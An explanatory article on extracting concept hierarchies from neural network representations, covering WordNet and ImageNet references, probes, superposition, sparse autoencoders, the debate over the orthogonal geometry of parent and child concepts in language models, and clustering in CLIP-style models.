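# Extracting concept ontologies from neural network representations

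## What a concept ontology is and how networks represent concepts

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into long lists of numbers before producing an output. Extracting a concept ontology means recovering from those numbers a set of concepts that people can name, such as *bird* or *owl*, and the relations between them, such as the fact that every owl is a bird. This is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they compute. It combines the search for readable structure inside networks with the building of ontologies, which lexicographers and computer scientists have done by hand since at least the 1980s. The search for structure is about as old. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how a network can spread one concept over many of its units.

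### Ontologies and hierarchies

In philosophy, an ontology is a system of categories that accounts for some view of the world. Computer scientists use the word for something engineers build, which *Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) describes as a vocabulary for some part of reality plus explicit assumptions about what its words are intended to mean. A vocabulary that contains *animal*, *bird* and *owl* becomes an ontology once someone adds assumptions such as "every owl is a bird". Guarino's simplest case is a hierarchy in which general concepts subsume more specific ones, and most work on neural networks considers only that case.

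The relation that holds such a hierarchy together is *is-a*. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, write it as an implication. A concept $P$ is a parent of a concept $C$ if, for every instance $v$,

$$C(v) \Rightarrow P(v).$$

Every owl is a bird, so *bird* is the parent and *owl* is the child. The relation goes only one way, since many birds are not owls. It is also transitive, so if owls are birds and birds are animals, owls are animals.

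Part-whole relations behave differently from is-a relations. A wing is part of a bird but not a kind of bird, so being a wing does not imply being a bird. Parts do pass down the is-a hierarchy, so an owl has wings because birds have them. But chains of parts soon sound wrong. A door has a handle and a house has a door, yet few people would say that the house has a handle. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, discuss this example and note that linguists have proposed six or seven separate part-whole relations. Wings and birds appear in the same photographs, so an extraction method that looks only at which concepts occur together can easily mistake *wing* for a kind of *bird*. Some researchers accept children that are not kinds of their parent. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, deliberately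 count *tennis racket* as a child of *tennis* because it is a specific aspect of the more general topic.

Hierarchies also differ in shape. In a tree, every concept except the topmost has exactly one parent, so if *bird* is the parent of *owl*, *predator* cannot be one too. A directed acyclic graph allows a concept to have several parents. Its arrows run from general to specific, and no path of arrows returns to its starting point. Grandien and colleagues use this form and leave out every arrow that a longer path already implies. For example, if there are arrows from *animal* to *bird* and from *bird* to *owl*, they draw none from *animal* to *owl*.

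### WordNet and ImageNet as human references

Most studies that extract a hierarchy from a network compare it with WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its basic entry is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning, and labelled pointers connect the synsets. The main pointer for nouns is called "is-a". Miller and colleagues give the chain from *canary* through *finch*, *passerine*, *bird* and *vertebrate* to *animal*, and report that such chains seldom exceed a dozen levels. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counted more than 118,000 word forms and explained that a noun usually has only one immediate parent, which makes the noun network close to a tree. *Piano* is an exception because it is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. Volunteers and researchers now maintain a successor, the Open English Wordnet,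 whose 2025 edition moved proper nouns into a separate resource.

WordNet records the judgement of lexicographers working from a contested theory of memory. In experiments from 1969, people confirmed "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and that faster than "a canary has skin", as if they had to move up from *canary* to *bird* to *animal* to find the answer. Later experiments found that people also confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", even though the theory places both directly under *bird*. Miller and colleagues, who created WordNet, kept the hierarchy and attributed the reaction times to word use. They also concede that the deepest chains consist mostly of technical terms, such as *odd-toed ungulate* between *Shetland pony* and *animal*. A network that lacks this concept differs from WordNet in the same way most English speakers do.

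ImageNet applies the same hierarchy to pictures. It holds 14,197,122 images under 21,841 WordNet synsets, according to *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018). Its is-a file is a graph in which a class can have more than one parent. For example, *heifer* falls under both *cow* and *young mammal*. *Hierarchical Deep Learning Architecture For 10K Objects Classification* (2015) describes one way to turn this graph into a tree, by keeping only the deepest branch for each class. This is done for convenience and discards true relations.

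Most vision models train on a much smaller selection of 1,000 classes. The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition chose these so that no class is an ancestor of another, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A photograph may therefore carry the label *great grey owl*, but none carries the label *bird* or *animal*. If a classifier trained on these labels has a concept of birds, it formed that concept without a *bird* label. Researchers who want general labels have to add them from WordNet. The experiments in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), for instance, use 55 high-level synsets such as *plant*, *tool* and *vehicle*, and attach each one to every image whose class descends from it. The selection is also uneven, with too few classes of people for any method to recover a sensible hierarchy of them. *Patterns, predictions, and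 actions* (2021) points out that only three of the 1,000 classes belong to the *person* branch: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

### Activation vectors, probes and concept directions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, or its activation vector. For example, Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe an image classifier whose first ten layers turn an image $x$ into a vector $z = \Phi(x)$. They hold that a single coordinate of such a vector, or neuron, typically mixes several human-readable properties, which would complicate the obvious approach of reading the vector one neuron at a time. How common such mixing is remains in dispute.

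A probe avoids the question by looking at the whole vector. To build one for *owl*, a researcher collects activation vectors for images with and without owls, labels them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe predicts "owl" whenever

$$w \cdot z + b > 0,$$

where $z$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a learned threshold. Geometrically the probe places a flat boundary between the two groups, and $w$ points straight across it, from the side without owls to the side with them. This makes $w$ a concept direction, a direction in representation space along which the presence of a concept seems to vary. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in vision models under the name concept activation vector.

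A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because the researcher trains the probe separately and it may pick up a mere correlation. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) repeats this caution from earlier critics. An unsuccessful probe does not show that the information is absent. In one study of a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers first probed for black and white pieces and reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When they instead probed for "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The model had encoded the board position, but not in the terms the researchers first chose. Any ontology made of concepts that people chose in advance can miss structure in the same way.

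The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks generally store concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues and quotes that paper's wording: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The hypothesis has some intuitive support because networks consist largely of multiplications and additions, which can read or change a direction with little distortion. Word vectors supplied early evidence, since the step from *king* to *queen* roughly matches the step from *man* to *woman*. But even there the pattern was inconsistent. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

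The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept they use as a direction, has clear counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits a repeating sequence but needs more than one direction to represent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, has abundant support and is hard to refute, because each success concerns one concept in one model. In the language model LLaMA2 7B, for example, researchers found directions for gender, plurality and the link between a country and its capital, but did not find one for the part-whole relation. Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has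 a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of linearity that researchers often conflate. First, a flat boundary may separate owls from everything else. Second, moving along one fixed direction may consistently make any input more owl-like. Third, the vector for a combination, such as an owl in snow, may equal the sum of the vectors for *owl* and *snow*. Probes test only for the boundary, while sparse autoencoders, the most widely used extraction tool, assume that concept vectors add in this way.

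### Superposition

A layer with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so if the concepts' directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that when directions are only almost at right angles, a measurement along one also picks up some of the others.

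Take a layer with two dimensions and three concepts, *owl*, *piano* and *bicycle*, whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{owl} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{piano} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{bicycle} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

We measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activation vector by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. A photograph of an owl gives the vector $(1, 0)$, with readings of 1 for *owl* and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference and leaves exactly 1 for *owl* and 0 for the others. An owl sitting on a piano gives the sum $(0.5, 0.87)$, with readings of 0.5 for *owl*, 0.5 for *piano* and −1 for the third concept, so both concepts present still register, but at half strength. If all three objects appear together, the vectors add up to $(0, 0)$ and every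 reading is zero.

Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur at once, but a concept in a hierarchy always occurs with the broader concepts above it. If the three directions represented *animal*, *bird* and *owl* instead, every photograph of an owl would contain all three concepts, so the vector for an owl would always be zero. A network that stores a hierarchy has to arrange its concepts differently.

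Larger layers can hold far more concepts than this example suggests. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of concepts a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one. So the number of neurons is a poor guide to how many concepts there are to find.

### Sparse autoencoders

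Probes find concepts that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to take activation vectors apart into a few ingredients and put them together again, an approach that Barez and colleagues trace to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. The original network stays unchanged throughout. The standard version has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

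$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector of $d$ numbers from the original network. The encoder first subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a learned offset that stands for a typical activation vector. It then multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, a table of weights with one row for each of $m$ features, and adds $b_{\text{enc}}$, which sets a threshold for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves $f(x)$, a list of $m$ activation strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies these by $W_{\text{dec}}$, whose columns are the features' directions, and adds the offset back to produce $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$. The set of $m$ directions is the dictionary, and $m$ is usually at least several times $d$ so that the dictionary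 can include concepts in superposition.

Training adjusts both tables and both offsets to make the following loss small, on average over a large collection of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the sum of squared differences between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second adds up the activation strengths, so it penalises explanations that use many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers usually fix every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

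The three directions from the last example can serve as a dictionary with $d = 2$ and $m = 3$. Let the encoder's rows equal the decoder's columns and set both offsets to zero. The owl photograph then gives $f(x) = (1, 0, 0)$, a perfect reconstruction and a loss of $\lambda$. The owl on the piano gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, a reconstruction of half the correct length and a loss of $0.25 + \lambda$. The L0 is the number of active features, which is one for the first input and two for the second. Papers report its average over many inputs as the standard measure of how sparse an SAE is. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the L0 by keeping only the $k$ strongest features.

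Many of the resulting features are easy to interpret. Early work found one for words that begin with "w" in a small language model, and Anthropic researchers later found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they could amplify to make the model talk about the bridge. But the loss doesn't measure meaning or relations between meanings, and the penalty discourages hierarchy. Describing an owl with three active features (*animal*, *bird* and *owl*) incurs a larger penalty than using a single feature whose direction combines them. One result is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on inputs that a more specific feature already covers.

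### From a list to an ontology

An SAE produces an unordered list of features, often tens of thousands of them. A reader who wants to know what a model has learned about birds has no category to search. Several features may represent nearly the same concept, and Barez and colleagues count such duplicates among the known failures of SAEs. The lack of order causes the most trouble in steering, where a researcher changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening features. Grandien and colleagues observe that steering with an unordered list means finding and adjusting many features at once. To keep birds out of an image generator's output, a researcher must find the features for owls, canaries and every other bird, and any they miss will stay active. With a correct hierarchy, they could select *bird* and everything below it, but a wrong link would switch off something unrelated to birds.

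Methods that turn representations into an ontology differ widely, but each needs some way to choose the units, find the relations between them, name the nodes and check the result. The units may be single neurons, SAE features, probe directions, or the average activation vector of each class.

Similarity can show that *owl* and *bird* are related, but it doesn't show which is the parent, because it is symmetric. Determining the parent requires something asymmetric. One candidate is how often each unit is active given the other. *Bird* should be active on nearly every input that activates *owl*, while *owl* should be active on only a few of those that activate *bird*. Clustering methods determine the parent by construction, because they create each parent by merging its children.

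Researchers name units from a fixed vocabulary such as WordNet, or have a person or a language model name each unit based on the inputs that activate it most. Methods that start from an existing ontology take both the names and the relations from it, so they only have to find the matching units. To check the result, researchers compare it with a human reference or, if none fits, test whether it behaves as a hierarchy should, for example whether parents are active when their children are.

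Schwalbe and colleagues average the image vectors of each class, merge the closest averages step by step, and give each merged group the nearest name from WordNet, so an early mistake carries through all the later steps. When they applied this method to ten everyday classes in one vision-language model, it grouped *bird* with *deer* and named their shared parent *avifaunal*, a word that fits only the bird.

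## How general and specific concepts are arranged in representation space

The three directions in the superposition example cannot represent *animal*, *bird* and *owl*, because they would cancel out. In one proposed solution, the vector for a specific concept is its parent's vector plus a second vector at right angles to it. An extraction method could then look for this geometric pattern to find hierarchies. The evidence comes mainly from language models, where WordNet supplies a list of words for each concept.

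### Words and contexts in the output layer

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive this arrangement from the last step of a language model's computation. By then the model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a context vector $\lambda(x)$. It also stores an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability that $y$ comes next is

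$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}.$$

The product $\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)$ is the token's logit. Adding a vector to $\lambda(x)$ shifts the logits and so changes which tokens are likely to follow. Park and colleagues define concept vectors by this effect.

These probabilities do not determine the angles between word vectors. Someone could stretch all the unembedding vectors in one direction and shrink the context vectors to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. A claim about right angles therefore needs a rule for measuring them. Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to, have directions at right angles. They call a measure with this property a causal inner product and estimate it by whitening:

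$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]).$$

This subtracts the average word vector and rescales the rest, so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction.

### A child as its parent plus a refinement

Adding the vector for *animal* to a context should make animal words more likely without affecting unrelated concepts. It should not make *owl* more likely relative to *trout*, since a vector that did so would mix *animal* with a narrower concept. Park and colleagues prove that a vector can meet these conditions only if every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has the same inner product with it. All other words must share a lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The shared value within a concept also gives its vector a definite length, which is needed for subtracting one concept vector from another to make sense.

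Three dimensions are enough for an illustration. Let the concept vectors be

$$\text{animal} = (1,0,0), \quad \text{bird} = (1,1,0), \quad \text{fish} = (1,0,1),$$

and let the word vectors be $(1,1,-1)$ for *owl*, $(1,-1,1)$ for *trout* and $(0,0,0)$ for *piano*. Adding a vector to the context then changes the logits as follows:

| Vector added | *owl* | *trout* | *piano* |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | +1 | +1 | 0 |
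| bird | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| bird − animal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row contains the main idea of the proof. The difference between the two concept vectors favours birds over other animals and has no effect on anything else, so it represents the choice of *bird* within *animal*. Adding the animal vector must not affect that choice, which means that the two have to be at right angles:

$$\text{animal} \cdot (\text{bird} - \text{animal}) = 0.$$

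A child concept's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. The same holds at the next level down, where the step from *bird* to *owl* is at right angles to the step from *animal* to *bird*. Siblings share their parent's component, so they point in similar directions. In the example, the cosine of the angle between *bird* and *fish* is 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

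Park and colleagues point out that separate sparse autoencoder features for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird* would be hard to disentangle because their directions are so similar. The entries would separate cleanly if the dictionary had one for *animal* and others for what distinguishes mammals and birds from other animals. Some later autoencoder designs build in this structure.

The concept vectors for a set of alternatives, such as *mammal*, *bird* and *fish*, are the corners of a shape. Park and colleagues show that this shape must be a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can adjust the probability of each alternative freely. If the corners for *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* lay on a single line, any movement along it that made *fish* more likely would also change the relative probability of *mammal* and *bird*.

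### The test on WordNet

All of this depends on such vectors existing. To test this, Park and colleagues took every WordNet synset with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google with 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens. This left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. Each synset's word list included the words of all its descendants, so "dog" counted towards both *mammal* and *animal*. For each list, they estimated the direction along which its words have a high average value and little spread.

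The researchers fitted each concept's vector on 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for all others. The held-out words averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0.

A second test measured how adding the vectors changes the output. Adding the vector that leads from *plant* to *animal* raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the logits of mammal words relative to reptile words by an average of only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so individual pairs of words did shift, in both directions. This test is weaker than the one with held-out words because Park and colleagues fitted these vectors on the complete word lists.

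The cosine between a parent vector and its child's refinement was close to zero across the noun and verb hierarchies in Gemma-2B and the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, it was clearly different from zero. The result therefore depends on the inner product, and the method used to estimate that inner product works only for the final layer. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of internal layers as an open question, although most extraction methods use activation vectors from those layers.

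### Do random concepts pass the same test?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results would appear with almost any concepts. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and simplices. They found them again when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. *Joy* was at right angles to *sadness*, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

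Part of their explanation is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two of them averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. This cannot by itself produce the parent-child result, because the refinement already contains the parent. Suppose that $p$ and $c$ are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles. Then

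$$\cos(c - p,\ p) = \frac{-\lVert p\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert p\rVert^2} \approx -0.71,$$

far from the zero that Park and colleagues predict for a true parent. When they paired each concept with a randomly chosen parent, the cosines were indeed far from zero.

The overlap between word lists is a more serious problem. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors are all at right angles with length 1. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and make *a* alone a "lant", a kind of blegg. If the vector for a category is the average of its tokens, then

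$$\text{blegg}\cdot\text{lant} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{blegg}\cdot\text{blegg} = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

so the refinement from *blegg* to *lant* is exactly orthogonal to *blegg*, even though both categories are invented. (Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2 rather than 0. Averages follow the scaling in Park and colleagues' definition, and with them the argument works.) Any categories whose word lists are nested will pass in this way.

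Park and colleagues confirm in the published version of their paper that, with complete word lists, even shuffled word vectors give cosines near zero. They therefore added a control that drew a separate random 70 per cent of the words for each concept, so that a child's sample includes words missing from its parent's. The shuffled vectors then gave a cosine of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. The drop is close to what the averaging argument predicts, which is about −0.24 for unrelated word vectors and a child that covers half of its parent's words. The real vectors for *bird* still give a cosine near zero because the birds missing from the *animal* sample resemble the animals in it.

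The control supports the parent-child result but does not address the simplices. A handful of random points in a 2,048-dimensional space almost always form a simplex, so finding one reveals little about a category. Park and colleagues replied that some contexts make both *joy* and *sadness* more likely, so their measure gives no reason to expect the two to have opposite directions. Golechha and colleagues remained concerned about steering, because adding *joy* in such a space would not reduce *sadness*.

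### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

The parent-child pattern may also have a simpler cause than the demands of steering. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. They start with word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector per word from the words around it. Earlier work had shown that its vectors approximately encode a table of the following kind:

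$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. The entry is positive when the two words occur close together more often than they would by chance.

Nava and Wyart computed this table from English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart. The average entry fell steadily as the number of steps between two words in WordNet increased. The curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps, fits these averages well, so each extra step reduces the average by about 71 per cent. The rest of their theory follows from this decline.

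A tree with four leaves shows how. Let *owl* and *canary* be birds, and let *oak* and *pine* be trees. Suppose each word has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling and 0.2 to the words on the other side of the root:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of this table are the patterns that it only rescales when multiplied with them, and the eigenvalue is the factor. For the pattern $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, the first row gives $1 + 0.5 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 1.1$, and the other rows give 1.1 or −1.1 to match. The complete set is:

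| Pattern over *owl*, *canary*, *oak*, *pine* | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | birds from trees |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | *owl* from *canary* |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | *oak* from *pine* |

These patterns become the principal components of the word vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most. To obtain the coordinates, each pattern is scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. This gives

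$$\text{owl} = (0.69,\ 0.52,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad \text{canary} = (0.69,\ 0.52,\ -0.5,\ 0).$$

A word2vec model limited to two dimensions would keep only the first two coordinates. It would distinguish birds from trees but put *owl* and *canary* at the same point. The leading components thus capture broad distinctions, and finer distinctions need more dimensions.

The parent-child pattern appears too. The average of the two birds is $(0.69, 0.52, 0, 0)$, and the step from that average to *owl* is $(0, 0, 0.5, 0)$, which is at right angles to the average. Four completely unrelated words would also pass this check, because the lists are nested. But their eigenvalues would all equal 1, so their components would have no order. The order of the components is therefore better evidence of a hierarchy than the right angles.

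Nava and Wyart prove that the order holds for every perfectly regular tree in which similarity depends only on distance and falls as distance grows. Their trees also include general words, such as *bird*. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be sorted into separate groups, one for each branching point and one for patterns that vary only with depth. The calculation for a tall subtree contains the calculation for a shorter one, so the main split of the taller subtree always has an eigenvalue at least as large. WordNet is irregular, so the result holds only approximately for real words.

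Because the last two patterns in the example have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is an equally valid eigenvector. One such mixture, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, groups *owl* with *oak*. A method that named each component separately could therefore report a category that the vectors do not contain, so the components at one level are reliable only as a group.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B and have a clear main sense. From these they sampled regular trees of 15 words, with two children at every branching point. Only 21 root concepts had enough suitable descendants, and each contributed up to 5,000 trees. For every tree, they compared the space spanned by the top $k$ predicted components with the space spanned by the top $k$ measured ones, which avoids the problem of mixed components. Their score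 is 1 for a perfect match and averages $k/15$ for a random space.

Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the predictions clearly better than they did after shuffling. They also beat a stricter control that kept each tree's words and only rearranged their positions. With smaller trees of seven words, the number of usable roots rose to 144, and most of them still beat the stricter control. The choice of an exponential curve made little difference.

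Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words as input and read the activation vectors from the middle layer. The alignment was much weaker than for the unembedding vectors, but still above the shuffled controls. They tested only one layer per model and gave the words no context, so other layers or words in context may show stronger alignment.

### Where the two accounts differ

Nava and Wyart also ran Park and colleagues' parent-child test on vectors built only from the fitted curve, using the same separate 70 per cent samples. The refinements were again nearly orthogonal to their parents. This control answered the random-concept objection, but it cannot show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, because vectors built from word statistics also pass it.

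The accounts make different predictions. In Park and colleagues' account, ideal concept vectors are exactly orthogonal, and any deviation comes from noise or imperfect training. The co-occurrence account predicts small deviations even without noise. It also predicts the same geometry in word2vec and the order of the components, which the steering argument does not address. The supporting results also differ in whether they depend on whitening. The orthogonality in Gemma disappears without it, whereas Nava and Wyart found the coarse-to-fine order with and without it.

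The co-occurrence account has better evidence so far because its additional predictions held up. But the fact that word statistics can produce the pattern does not prove that they produced it in Gemma. Nava and Wyart have no theory of how a transformer would learn these statistics during training, and their artificial vectors reproduced the parent-child pattern with more scatter than Gemma's. The two explanations are also compatible, since an arrangement that arises from word statistics could still be useful for steering.

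If closeness between vectors reflects co-occurrence, an extraction method that relies on closeness will pick up *wing* and *nest* along with the kinds of *bird*.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Both accounts give each concept one vector, which does not suit every concept. Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that some concepts in language models are inherently multi-dimensional. A simplex also spans several dimensions, but each of its corners is a concept with its own vector. In a circle of weekdays, the meaning lies in the order of the points, which a tree cannot represent. Nava and Wyart cite related work that also traces such shapes to co-occurrence. Continuous attributes, such as a month's season or a city's location, produce circles and maps, whereas is-a relations produce branching splits.

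A word's unembedding vector is the same wherever the word appears, but the activation vector for *owl* inside a model depends on the sentence around it. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) therefore treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context. They studied 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to aspects such as the word's category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in which direction each word's vector moved.

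A prompt shifted different words in different ways. The leading principal component accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in these shifts, so one vector cannot describe what a prompt does to all concepts. The differences were partly systematic. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, though these correlations were modest (about −0.2 to −0.4).

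The relations between words were more stable than the vectors. Hu and colleagues used the pattern of which words shift alike in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how held-out words shift in three models from other families. They predicted both the size and the direction of the shifts well above chance. The models also resembled each other more than they resembled word2vec or a similar co-occurrence method, and this gap widened in later layers, so co-occurrence counts alone do not explain everything that models share about concepts in context. Hu and colleagues did not test is-a relations, so it remains unknown whether a parent concept stays above its children as the context changes.

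## Clustering representations into a named tree

The most direct way to turn vectors into a hierarchy is to group the classes whose vectors lie closest together, then group the groups, until a single group contains everything. Schwalbe and colleagues did this for vision-language models and named every group. They ran the procedure on 13 models, nine of them versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and compared the resulting trees with hand-built ontologies.

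CLIP and similar models have two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors in the same space. Training pulls each image's vector towards that of its caption, so a photograph of an owl should end up near the words "a photo of an owl". To classify a photograph, researchers compare its vector with that of every class name and choose the closest. They call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples. The shared space also helps with naming, because researchers can compare any vector in it with the vectors of words. *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (2024) examines what such models capture about hierarchies that people have already defined, whereas clustering has to produce the hierarchy itself.

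### From class averages to a tree

The user first supplies the leaves, which are the most specific classes in the tree. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, these are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each leaf gets one vector, which is the average over its training photographs, the average over text descriptions, or the mean of the two. Agglomerative clustering then merges the two closest clusters, again and again, until one remains. Schwalbe and colleagues measure closeness by cosine distance:

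$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of leaves with one from each cluster.

Suppose that four class averages lie in a plane, with *bird* at 0 degrees, *deer* at 30, *horse* at 70 and *ship* at 150. Their distances are:

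| | *deer* | *horse* | *ship* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bird* | 0.13 | 0.66 | 1.87 |
| *deer* | | 0.23 | 1.50 |
| *horse* | | | 0.83 |

*Bird* and *deer* merge first, and *ship* merges last. *Deer* is also the closest class to *horse*, but it is already paired with *bird*, so *horse* can only join that pair, at an average distance of 0.45.

Each merge creates a parent whose vector is the mean of its two children's vectors, rescaled to length 1. The parent of *bird* and *deer* points at 15 degrees. Merging it with *horse*, at 70 degrees, creates a parent that points halfway between them, at 42.5 degrees. *Horse* therefore counts as much as *bird* and *deer* together. An average over all three leaves would point at about 33 degrees.

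The definition of is-a justifies merging clusters into a parent. If every owl is a bird, the owl vectors are part of the cloud of bird vectors, so a parent's cloud must cover its children's clouds. Merging any two clusters produces a parent with this property, so only the closeness of the two clusters suggests that the parent is a real concept.

### Naming the groups

The candidate names are nouns and adjectives from WordNet, and the text encoder computes a vector for each from its synonyms and definition. Schwalbe and colleagues give each group a different name, choosing the assignment that minimizes the total distance between groups and their names. A group therefore does not always get its closest name. For example, if group A is 0.10 from *animal* and 0.12 from *mammal*, and group B is 0.11 from *animal* and 0.30 from *mammal*, both are closest to *animal*. B gets that name and A gets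 *mammal*, because the total distance is then 0.23 rather than 0.40.

The misnamed group *avifaunal*, which joined *bird* with *deer*, comes from representations of photographs in SigLIP, a Google model. Averaging the representations in a class preserves whatever its photographs have in common, including the scenery, so shared woodland backgrounds may have caused the two animals to be grouped. Schwalbe and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they recommend removing background bias in future work.

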